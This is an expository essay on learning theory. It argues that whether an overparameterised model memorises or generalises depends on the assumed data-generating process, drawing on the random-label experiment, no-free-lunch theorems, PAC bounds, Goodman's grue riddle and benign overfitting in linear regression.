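# Memorisation and generalisation in overparameterised models: how the verdict depends on the assumed data-generating process

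## What memorising and generalising mean

A machine learning model, such as a photograph classifier or a language model, *generalises* when it predicts well on cases outside its training examples, and *memorises* when it retains the examples themselves. Modern neural networks often have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. Many different settings of these parameters can reproduce every answer in the training data but give different predictions on other cases. A diagnostic model that has only memorised its training patients is of no use for diagnosing new ones, and a model that retains private records may reveal them. Any judgement about whether a model has memorised or generalised also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about where the new cases come from.

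### Risk, and the process it refers to

A *training set* is a finite list of examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x$ is an input, such as the pixels of an image, and $y$ its label, such as "cat". A model is a function $f$ from inputs to predictions. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on each mistake; the simplest one is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *training error*, or empirical risk, is the average loss on the training set:

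$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

To speak of new cases one needs a further ingredient, the *data-generating process* $P$. This is the mechanism or probability distribution from which the training data, and the cases that will judge the model, are supposed to come. The *population risk* is the expected loss on a fresh case from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

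*Same Model, Same Optimizer -- Different Generalization* (Gonon, 2026) explains training error and population risk with a baking example. A cook chooses a temperature and a baking time and tries them on several cakes. The training error is the share of these cakes that turn out bad, and the population risk is the share expected to turn out bad among all future cakes baked at those settings. The population risk can't be calculated from the training error because $P$ is unknown, so practitioners estimate it with a *held-out test* on examples set aside from the same collection.

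The difference $R_P(f) - \hat R(f)$ is the *generalisation gap*. Gonon describes generalisation as population error staying close to training error, that is, a small gap. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), an algorithm generalises if the hypothesis it produces has a small population risk. A small gap guarantees this only when the training error is also small. A model that guesses at random, for example, has almost no gap because it does equally badly on training data and new data. Here, "generalises relative to $P$" means low population risk under $P$. For a model with zero training error, the choice of definition makes no difference because the gap and the population risk are equal.

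The subscript in $R_P(f)$ matters because a rule's risk depends on the data distribution $P$. A rule that forecasts "dry" every day has a risk of 0.05 where one day in twenty is wet, and 0.6 where three days in five are wet. *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by writing risk as a function of a distribution over parameters and a distribution over data. The function equals the training error when the data distribution is the training sample, and the population risk when it is the population. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) computes population risk on a test distribution that may differ from the one behind the training data.

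The statement "this model generalises" is incomplete unless it specifies the data-generating process $P$. Most of the literature leaves $P$ out because it assumes that one fixed $P$ supplies both the training data and the test cases. This omission is harmless as long as everyone has the same $P$ in mind.

### Many settings that fit the same data

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, describes overparameterised models as those with many more tunable parameters than data points. That comparison is a rule of thumb for the property that matters here, so we call a model *overparameterised* when many different settings of its parameters fit the training data exactly.

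Suppose the model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the only training example is the input $(1, 1)$ with label 2. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(-50, 52)$ all fit this example perfectly, but for the new input $(1, 0)$ they predict 1, 2 and −50. The training data do not determine which prediction is right.

Even small neural networks can be overparameterised. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a simple two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any labels to $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights, which is small by present standards. However, many large language models are not overparameterised by parameter count, as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

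A model *interpolates* the data when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. If many parameter settings interpolate, the one that training reaches depends on *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer one fitting solution to another. In the example with two weights, suppose that training starts from $(0, 0)$ and uses gradient descent, the standard method of nudging parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Every nudge is a multiple of the one input $(1, 1)$, so the two weights stay equal and training ends at $(1, 1)$. This is the fitting solution with the smallest norm, meaning the one closest to zero, and gradient descent reaches it without any explicit instruction to prefer it.

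A bias can also be deliberate. Wilson uses a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data fall on a straight line, infinitely many curves pass through them, and the penalty selects the line. The same model can also fit pure noise. He calls this a *soft* inductive bias because it ranks the solutions without excluding any.

### Two senses of memorising

People who say that a model has "just memorised" its data usually conflate two claims. The first is that the model fits the training examples but fails on new ones, and the second is that it contains information about particular examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines memorisation in the second sense, as the rote storage of specific training data, and observes that pockets of it coexist with broad generalisation. The word "overfitting" also combines two ideas. According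 to the survey *Deep learning* (2021), it often means both fitting the data too closely and predicting badly as a result, although practice has shown that such a close fit need not lead to bad predictions.

A pure case of rote learning appears in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026). Place a narrow bump of radius $r$ on each training input and give it the height of that input's label:

$$f_r(x) = \sum_i y_i\, \phi\big((x - x_i)/r\big).$$

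If $r$ is small enough for the bumps not to overlap, the function returns every training label exactly, and zero outside the bumps. When the test cases are spread over the space, hardly any land on a bump. As $r$ shrinks, the risk approaches that of a model that always outputs zero, so the function memorises in both senses.

A model can also store its training examples but use wider bumps. A *kernel predictor* has the form $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, where $K$ measures how similar two inputs are and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from the training labels. Every prediction is therefore computed from the stored training examples. Zhang and colleagues built such a predictor for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and chose the weights so that it fitted every training label. Its error on the test digits was 1.2%, and adding regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions)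 brought no improvement. Like the model with narrow bumps, this one keeps all its examples, but it still predicts well. The difference comes from how far the influence of each stored example extends and from a property of the data-generating process, namely whether digits that look alike tend to have the same label.

Memorising training labels is sometimes part of the task. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study data in which a rule determines most of the labels and a fraction $\varepsilon$ are random. The random labels represent facts that no rule can predict, such as the name of a capital city. They score the same predictor on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels it saw in training. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these facts from labelling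 errors, so they are worth storing only because the evaluation includes recall.

This section uses different names for the two senses of memorising. A model *memorises relative to $P$* if it fits the training data but has high population risk under $P$. *Example-specific storage* is information in the model about particular training examples, beyond what the general pattern supplies. Example-specific storage concerns what the model contains, so it needs its own measures rather than a test score.

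### The random-label experiment

The modern discussion goes back to an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016. They took networks known to classify images well and trained each twice, once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", for example. They kept the architecture, optimiser and training settings the same.

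Most of the tests used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The networks were small versions of Inception and Alexnet, which are convolutional networks designed for images, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one with three layers of 512 units and the other with one. The accuracies below are percentages from runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

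| Network | Parameters per training image | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 33 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet | 28 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three layers | 35 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one layer | 24 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, which is chance. With true labels and no regularisation, it reached 99.53% in training and 59.80% on the test images. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily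 towards 90%. Explicit regularisation did not explain the good results on true labels. Test accuracy fell without it but remained far above chance, and on ImageNet dropout and weight decay together still let the network fit 91.18% of the random labels.

The experiment showed that capacity alone does not determine which solution training finds. Each of these architectures can represent both a function that predicts well and one that fits random labels, and the labels determined which one training found. This was a problem for the best-known theories of generalisation, which bound the gap between training and test error by the richness of the whole class of functions that a model can represent. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is the ability of a class to fit random labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum. The bounds remain true but are too loose to be useful. Gonon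 gives a short argument for binary classification. A bound that ignores the labels must hold for every labelling, including a random one, where no model can do better than an error of one half. It must therefore allow an error of one half for the true labels as well.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such enormous models are simple, and five years later they reissued the paper with the word "still" in its title. Wilson disagrees with both versions. In his view deep learning does not require a rethinking of generalisation "and it never did", because older theory already covers the case. He points to a bound that uses a *prior*, a probability distribution over hypotheses held before the data at hand are seen. Write $\pi(h)$ for the prior probability of the hypothesis $h$ and $\Delta$ for the range of the loss. With probability at least $1 -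 \delta$,

$$R_P(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the size of the hypothesis space. It depends on the prior probability of the hypothesis found by training, so a network with millions of parameters can still have a good guarantee if the prior favours hypotheses that compress into a small file. Wilson cites one such network on CIFAR10 for which a bound of this type caps the error at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. He also reports that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the results obtained with partly corrupted labels, which is good evidence that the phenomenon is not special to neural networks.

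Most researchers now accept that some preference for simple solutions is at work, but they disagree about where it comes from. Many attribute it to the optimiser. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes the optimiser altogether and considers a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all those that interpolate. If a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, closely approximates the true function, the random choice errs on a share of new cases of order at most $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This is because so many weight settings of the large network are equivalent to the small one that a random choice is unlikely to pick a solution that generalises badly. The procedure is infeasible in practice, and the bound is informative only when $n$ is well above $wdWD$. Still, the result suggests that part of the preference for simple solutions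 comes from the architecture. It also depends on an assumption about the data-generating process, that a small network can closely approximate the true function.

Wilson's bound also depends on the process, since the risk on its left-hand side is the risk under whatever $P$ generated the sample. In the random-label experiment, the new labels changed both the process and the weights that training reached, so the networks that scored 85.75% and 9.78% were different functions. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the same solution, fitted to the same training set, can generalise relative to one process that might have produced those data and memorise relative to another.

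## How one finite dataset fits many data-generating processes

A single trained solution can generalise relative to one data-generating process and memorise relative to another, even when both fit the training data equally well. This holds for any training set that omits some possible inputs, and the proof is short.

### Two labelling rules that agree on the training data

Take a classification task with two labels, 0 and 1, and a trained model $f$ that gives the right label for every training input. Let $S$ be the set of training inputs, and let $D$ be the distribution from which inputs come. Here are two rules that could have produced the labels:

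$$g_A(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad\quad g_B(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ 1 - f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S. \end{cases}$$

Process $P_A$ draws inputs from $D$ and labels them with $g_A$. Process $P_B$ draws inputs from the same $D$ and labels them with $g_B$. Both rules give each training input its observed label with certainty, so the likelihood of the training data is the same under both processes:

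$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} D(x_i).$$

Under $P_A$ the model $f$ never errs, so $R_{P_A}(f) = 0$. Under $P_B$ it is wrong on every input outside the training set, so $R_{P_B}(f) = 1 - D(S)$, where $D(S)$ is the probability that a new case repeats a training input. If the inputs are continuous measurements, exact repeats have probability zero and the risk is 1. The model therefore generalises relative to $P_A$ and memorises relative to $P_B$. The data and the weights are the same in both cases, unlike in the random-label experiment, and only the assumption about unseen inputs changes.

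With numerical labels, the error has no upper limit, because the second rule can add any amount to $f(x)$ away from the training inputs.

The rule $g_B$ can be written as a table of inputs and labels, like any other function, and nothing in the table marks the training inputs. It looks contrived because its definition refers to the training set, but the definition does so only for convenience. Anyone who wants to rule out $g_B$ needs a reason that does not come from the data.

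### Counting the completions

All the rules that agree with $f$ on some unseen inputs but not on others lie between $g_A$ and $g_B$. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count them with an example about oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three binary features give eight kinds of bowl and fully determine whether a bowl is tasty (T) or not (N). The paper's training set covers six of the eight kinds, but the count below uses five, which leaves three unseen kinds and $2^3 = 8$ ways to label them.

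Suppose the five kinds seen so far are 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, and none was tasty. The models "no bowl is tasty" and "only 111 is tasty" both fit these data. The table shows how many unseen kinds each model gets right under each completion.

| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | "No bowl is tasty": correct | "Only 111 is tasty": correct |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 3 | 2 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 3 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 1 |
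| T, N, N | 2 | 1 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 0 |
| T, T, T | 0 | 1 |

The two columns hold the same numbers in a different order. Across the eight completions, each model gets all three unseen kinds right once, two right three times, one right three times and none right once, for a total of 12 correct answers out of 24, or one half. Any other model that fits the five bowls has the same tally, because for each unseen kind exactly half of the completions agree with the model's prediction.

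With $u$ unseen inputs there are $2^u$ completions, and a fixed model gets exactly $k$ inputs right in $\binom{u}{k}$ of them. As $u$ grows, the model gets close to half of the unseen inputs right in almost all completions. With 1,000 unseen inputs, it gets 600 or more right in fewer than one completion in a billion. Real tasks have far more unseen inputs. For example, there are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

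### The no-free-lunch theorem and its uniform average

In 1996 David Wolpert published a general version of this count. His theorem covers learning algorithms, meaning any procedure that turns a training set into a model, and allows for noisy labels. It concerns the *off-training-set risk*, the expected error on inputs outside the training set. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the result, every learning algorithm has an expected off-training-set risk of one half if one averages uniformly over all the ways in which labels might depend on inputs. This holds for every sample size smaller than the number of possible inputs. The result became known as a *no-free-lunch theorem* because an algorithm that does better than guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others.

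Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between algorithms. It trains each candidate on part of the training data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts the rest worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that each procedure beats the other equally often, once wins and losses are weighted by their size. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation. In his view, this shared preference amounts to an undisputed prior over problems that nobody has managed to write down.

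The main objection is to giving all completions equal weight in the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, though it may look neutral. In the oatmeal example, after five unpleasant bowls, the sixth kind is tasty in four of the eight completions, so the probability that it is tasty is one half. If it is unpleasant too, four completions remain, and the seventh kind is tasty in two of them. The forecast stays at one half however many bowls anyone eats. George Boole noticed in 1854 that certain uniform assumptions have this effect. On this reading, the theorem is true but not very alarming, since it means that all algorithms do equally well in a world where seen cases carry no information about unseen ones.

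Wolpert had already replied in 1996 that a non-uniform weighting could favour any algorithm over any other, so people who rely on a particular algorithm must show that the real weighting favours theirs. In his 2020 chapter he adds that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and never recommended it as a belief about the world. He also proves that if an algorithm beats another over one set of distributions over problems, it does correspondingly worse over all the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this result treats all the distributions alike, so the same objection applies to it too. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability of facing one learning problem rather than another. If Wolpert wants to claim that all algorithms are equivalent, they say, he must defend the weighting behind the claim.

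They are right about equivalence. But the proof with two labelling rules uses no average, so it still supports a weaker theorem, that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Suppose the training inputs are fixed and the algorithm returns $f$. If the true rule is $g_B$, the algorithm errs on every unseen input, while a rival that returns $g_B$ whatever the data makes no mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version that covers random samples. If the sample contains no more than half of the possible inputs, every algorithm has some task on which its expected risk exceeds one quarter, although another algorithm solves that task perfectly.

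Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a *model* in the statistician's sense, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. These methods can be justified, but only relative to the chosen model. Sterkenburg gives an example from crystallography in *Values in Machine Learning*. A chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and infers that all samples do. The inference is good because the chemist already accepts that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. One sample would not support a similar conclusion about the size of the crystals. In a neural network, the corresponding assumption is unstated and comes from the architecture and training procedure.

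### What a guarantee has to assume

Proofs that learning works seem to contradict all this. The best known belong to the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents its central theorem as a partial answer to David Hume's question of why past cases should tell us anything about future ones. Let $H$ be a finite set of candidate rules that contains the true one, and draw

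$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

examples independently from a distribution $D$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every rule in $H$ that fits all the examples is right on at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of new cases from $D$.

The proof starts with a rule that errs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$, and fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $m$ given by the formula, this bound is at most $\delta$.

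The number of examples required grows with the size of $H$. Suppose that each input has 20 yes-or-no features, which gives about a million possible inputs, and that the learner wants at most 10% error with 95% confidence. Let $H$ contain the rules that require some features to be present, require others to be absent and ignore the rest. There are $3^{20}$ such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives 250 examples. If $H$ instead contains every possible labelling, the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times as many as there are inputs, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee about unseen inputs for a learner who excludes nothing in advance.

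So the theorem doesn't refute the construction with two labelling rules. It applies when $H$ is small enough to exclude nearly all rules like $g_B$, and this exclusion doesn't depend on the data.

The PAC guarantee also differs in timing, because it describes what to expect before anyone draws the data. Suppose the eight kinds of oatmeal are equally common, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are fixed in advance and agree on five of them. Five random bowls will all come from those five kinds with probability $(5/8)^5$, or about 10%, so the data will separate the two rules about nine times in ten. But if the rules agree on all five bowls, the data are equally probable under both and favour neither, however unlikely that outcome was beforehand. A critic who constructs $g_B$ after seeing the sample can always make it agree there. Wolpert objects more generally that learning guarantees hold the unknown rule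 fixed and average over datasets, whereas a practitioner knows the dataset and is uncertain about the rule.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an example about emeralds. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so we expect later ones to be green. Goodman defined an object as *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before that date. If the date is 1 January 2030, as in Aaronson's version, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore also evidence for "all emeralds are grue", but the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds first observed in 2030 will be blue.

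This is the earlier construction with the date as part of the input. The examined emeralds are the training set, "green" corresponds to $f$, and "grue" agrees with $f$ on the training set but differs from it elsewhere. Goodman's example is in one respect harder to resolve than the oatmeal example, because a random sample of bowls might have included the other three kinds, whereas no sample collected before 2030, however large, can include an emerald from 2030. The PAC theorem requires training and future cases to come from the same distribution, an assumption that Aaronson calls its most serious drawback.

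Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden in it, only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Let *bleen* mean blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. The two vocabularies are then symmetric, since a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise", and would find the date hidden in our word.

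Goodman's own solution was that "green", unlike "grue", has a record of successful use in past predictions, which he called *entrenchment*. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion rather pessimistic, since the record might be an accident of history. W. V. Quine tried to improve on Goodman's solution in 1969 by appealing to evolution. Humans notice similarities in colour because doing so helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust the categories that come naturally to them.

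Buckner doubts that this reassurance carries over to neural networks, which did not evolve as human vision did. His evidence is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on *adversarial examples*, images with small alterations that fool a classifier but not a person. Networks trained only on such images classified new, natural images well. When the researchers removed features that people cannot recognise from ordinary training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The obvious explanation is that some patterns invisible to people predict the label. The same labelled photographs thus support one rule based on visible shapes and another based on invisible patterns. Both rules predict ordinary photographs well, but they give different answers on altered ones. The invisible patterns differ from grue in that they have successfully predicted new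 cases, but they do show that real data can support rival projections.

### Whether simplicity can choose the process

Preferring the simpler process is a natural way to choose in all these examples, but Goodman's symmetry shows that which process is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. In our usual vocabulary, "green" is simpler than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards", and $f$ is usually simpler than $f$ with thousands of exceptions. A better criterion needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the vocabulary.

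The usual candidate is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$, such as a text or a table of labels, is the length in bits of the shortest program in the programming language $L$ that prints it. The choice of language matters, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages $L$ and $M$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

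The constant $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $M$ written in $L$. Putting this interpreter in front of a program written in $M$ lets the program run in $L$, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the program. As objects become more complex, $c$ becomes a negligible part of the total length.

The theorem is of limited help in ranking two hypotheses. If $x$ is shorter than $y$ in $L$, translating both into $M$ can add up to $c$ bits to $x$ and remove up to $c$ bits from $y$, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking in $M$ only when the gap in $L$ exceeds $2c$. An interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, and "grue" takes only a few more words to describe than "green", so the gap between them can be much smaller than $2c$.

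The generalisation bound that Wilson uses shows how much the choice of language can matter on a dataset of ordinary size. Give each hypothesis a prior probability of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its length in bits, and suppose that a hypothesis fits all the training data. Let its length be 100 bits in one language and 1,100 in another, a difference of only 125 bytes. With 1,000 training examples, the bound caps its risk at 0.19 in the first language and 0.62 in the second (at 95% confidence, for a loss between 0 and 1). On a two-label task, random guessing has a risk of 0.5, so the second cap is useless. With a million examples, the caps are 0.006 and 0.02, and the choice of language hardly matters.

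For emeralds, more data would not help. Suppose that "grue" takes 20 more bits to express than "green" in our language. The prior odds are then about a million to one in favour of green, but in the language that starts from "grue" and "bleen" they are about a million to one in favour of grue. Every green emerald found before 2030 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so finding one changes neither set of odds. Wolpert similarly criticises attempts to refute his theorems with Kolmogorov complexity for assuming a particular prior and then showing that some algorithms do better under it.

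Aaronson accepts that computational complexity theory does not solve the riddle, but he thinks it shows that the riddle matters less as learning problems grow. He asks how fast the descriptions of hypotheses must lengthen as the problems get larger. A language without a word for "green" might make each description ten times longer, or add only a fixed number of bits if the speaker defines the word once and reuses it. Such differences in vocabulary do not change whether the length grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem, so he calls grue a "small-n effect". The exception is a language that lacks some means of expression altogether. To someone without differential equations, Newton's mechanics would look like a huge table of planetary positions, no simpler than the ancient system of epicycles.

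This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary when comparing broad classes of hypotheses, but it helps little when comparing two short hypotheses on a single dataset, as in Goodman's example and many arguments about what a trained model has learned. Aaronson agrees that the choice of basic words could affect a prediction of emeralds' future colour. He thinks no analysis of language will explain why the world is easier to describe with "green" than with "grue", since that is a question about the world.

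### A proposal based on measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to break the symmetry by restricting the languages that count. He argues that most definitions of simplicity fail because we can make any theory look trivial by inventing a single symbol for all of it. For example, if a theory's laws are $A = 0$ and $B = 0$, defining $\Xi = A^2 + B^2$ reduces the whole theory to $\Xi = 0$. Scorzato regards this trick as the most general form of grue, and thinks a solution has to explain what is wrong with it.

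His explanation is that people can define any quantity they like but cannot measure any quantity they like. He postulates that a single direct measurement always yields a central value with a convex range of error, meaning one without gaps. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading is never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone first observes an emerald very close to midnight at the start of 2030, the instruments give a colour and a time, each with a small error, and together these form one connected box. If the observer is sure that the stone is green but unsure whether midnight has passed, the result in the grue/bleen vocabulary is "either grue or bleen", and the box splits into two separate pieces. Grue can still be measured with a colour detector and a clock, but by Scorzato's postulate it can't be measured directly with the same precision.

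Scorzato says that an instrument built to detect grue directly would either be less accurate than ordinary instruments or require a longer theory. A single range wide enough to cover both pieces would reduce accuracy because it would also admit combinations of colour and time that the original measurements exclude. Matching the accuracy of ordinary instruments would lengthen the theory by requiring new physical laws and at least one new observable quantity.

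With this restriction, he defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation in any language. Two formulations are equivalent only if they agree logically and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The formula $\Xi = 0$ generally fails the second condition, so it no longer counts as a short version of the original theory. A theory is preferable to a rival if it is no more complex and no less accurate, and strictly better on at least one count. By this standard, the green hypothesis is preferable to the grue hypothesis.

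The proposal gives a definite reason for treating the two words differently, which the invariance theorem does not. But that reason relies heavily on the postulate about direct measurement. Whether a range has gaps depends on which values count as neighbours, and a speaker of the grue language could dispute that too. Scorzato answers that what instruments can measure is a fact about the world, not a choice of words. This is plausible for colours and clocks, but less clearly so for the labels in a dataset, which often record a human judgement. He also accepts that scientists can only estimate epistemic complexity, usually from how a theory reads in ordinary scientific language, so the definition does not yet provide a number for ranking the processes that might have produced a set of labelled images.

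His claim to have solved the riddle is narrower than it sounds. He tests the rule by checking whether it picks the same theory as scientists in cases where they broadly agree, and the supporting case studies he lists are his own. He does not argue that the theories it selects are more likely to predict correctly, because he regards that as Hume's older problem and does not expect anyone to solve it. A scientist following his rule in 2029 would discard the grue hypothesis, but this would not show that the first emerald of 2030 will be green.

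## When a model that fits every example still predicts well

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a training run reaches depends on the learning method. How well that rule predicts new examples depends on the process that generated the data.

### One training case and three fits

The linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has a single training case, the input $(1, 2)$ with target 5. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits it exactly. Three common measures of weight size are each smallest at a different point on this line.

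| Quantity that the fit minimises | Weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Process for which the fit is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares ($\ell_2$ norm, squared) | (1, 2) | 1 | $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ |
| Sum of absolute values ($\ell_1$ norm) | (0, 2.5) | 0 | $y = 2.5x_2$ |
| Largest absolute value ($\ell_\infty$ norm) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 | $y = 1.67x_1 + 1.67x_2$ |

Each fit has zero risk under its own process. If new inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, using the weights (1, 2) when the true weights are (0, 2.5), or the reverse, gives an expected squared error of $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

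The choice of optimiser can determine which of these fits training reaches. As in the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squares, here $(1, 2)$. SignSGD uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so it moves both weights by equal steps and ends near $(1.67, 1.67)$. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, cite results that SignSGD and Adam select the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm in various regimes. An engineer who switches from gradient descent to Adam may therefore also change what they assume about the data-generating process, probably without meaning to.

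Statisticians often minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values when they expect only a few features to matter. The fit can be wrong even if only a few features do matter. For example, the weights $(5, 0)$ also use just one feature and fit the training case. If they are the true weights, the answer for $(1, 0)$ is 5.

Choosing the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares gives the lowest possible expected squared error if the true weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction, and the labels contain no noise. But whether the spread is the same in every direction depends on the features' units. If someone records the second feature in units twice as large, the training input becomes $(1, 1)$, gradient descent ends at the weights $(2.5, 2.5)$, and the prediction for $(1, 0)$ changes from 1 to 2.5.

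### Noise hidden in weak directions

The training label in this example was exact. When labels are noisy, the smallest-norm linear model that fits them all can still predict almost as well as the best linear rule, although statistics textbooks have long warned that interpolating noisy labels leads to bad predictions. This is called *benign overfitting*, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out the conditions for it in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

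Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row, and let the labels be $y = X\theta^* + \text{noise}$, where $\theta^*$ holds the best weights and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. With more features than examples, the smallest-norm fit is

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

For the single training case above, this gives $(1, 2) \times 5/5 = (1, 2)$.

Suppose that the target depends on one strong feature with variance 1, and that the inputs also have 10,000 weak features, each with variance 0.001, that are unrelated to the target. There are 100 training examples, and one label is too high by $\varepsilon$. The smallest-norm fit absorbs this error mostly by changing each weak feature's weight slightly, in proportion to that feature's value in the mislabelled example. A new input's weak features are unrelated to that example's, so the effects of these changes largely cancel and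 move its prediction by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{10{,}000} = \varepsilon/100$. The errors in all 100 labels together add a variance of about $100\sigma^2/10{,}000 = 0.01\sigma^2$.

The total variance of the weak features must also be small enough, or they will absorb the signal along with the noise. Here the total is 10, so the weak features act roughly like a penalty of strength 10 on the strong feature's squared weight. The fit recovers about $100/(100 + 10)$, or 91%, of the true weight. If each weak feature had variance 1, the total would be 10,000 and the fit would recover about 1%.

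Bartlett and colleagues express these requirements through the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). They define two *effective ranks*:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both are ways of counting the directions that remain after the $k$ strongest, with a discount if the remaining variances are unequal. If $m$ equal directions remain, both ranks are $m$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Up to constant factors, the label noise then raises the expected risk by

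$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ noisy examples, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from noise that affects predictions through the weak directions. The fitted model preserves the signal if $r_0/n$ is small. Overfitting is benign when $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all tend to zero as $n$ grows. In the example they are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01.

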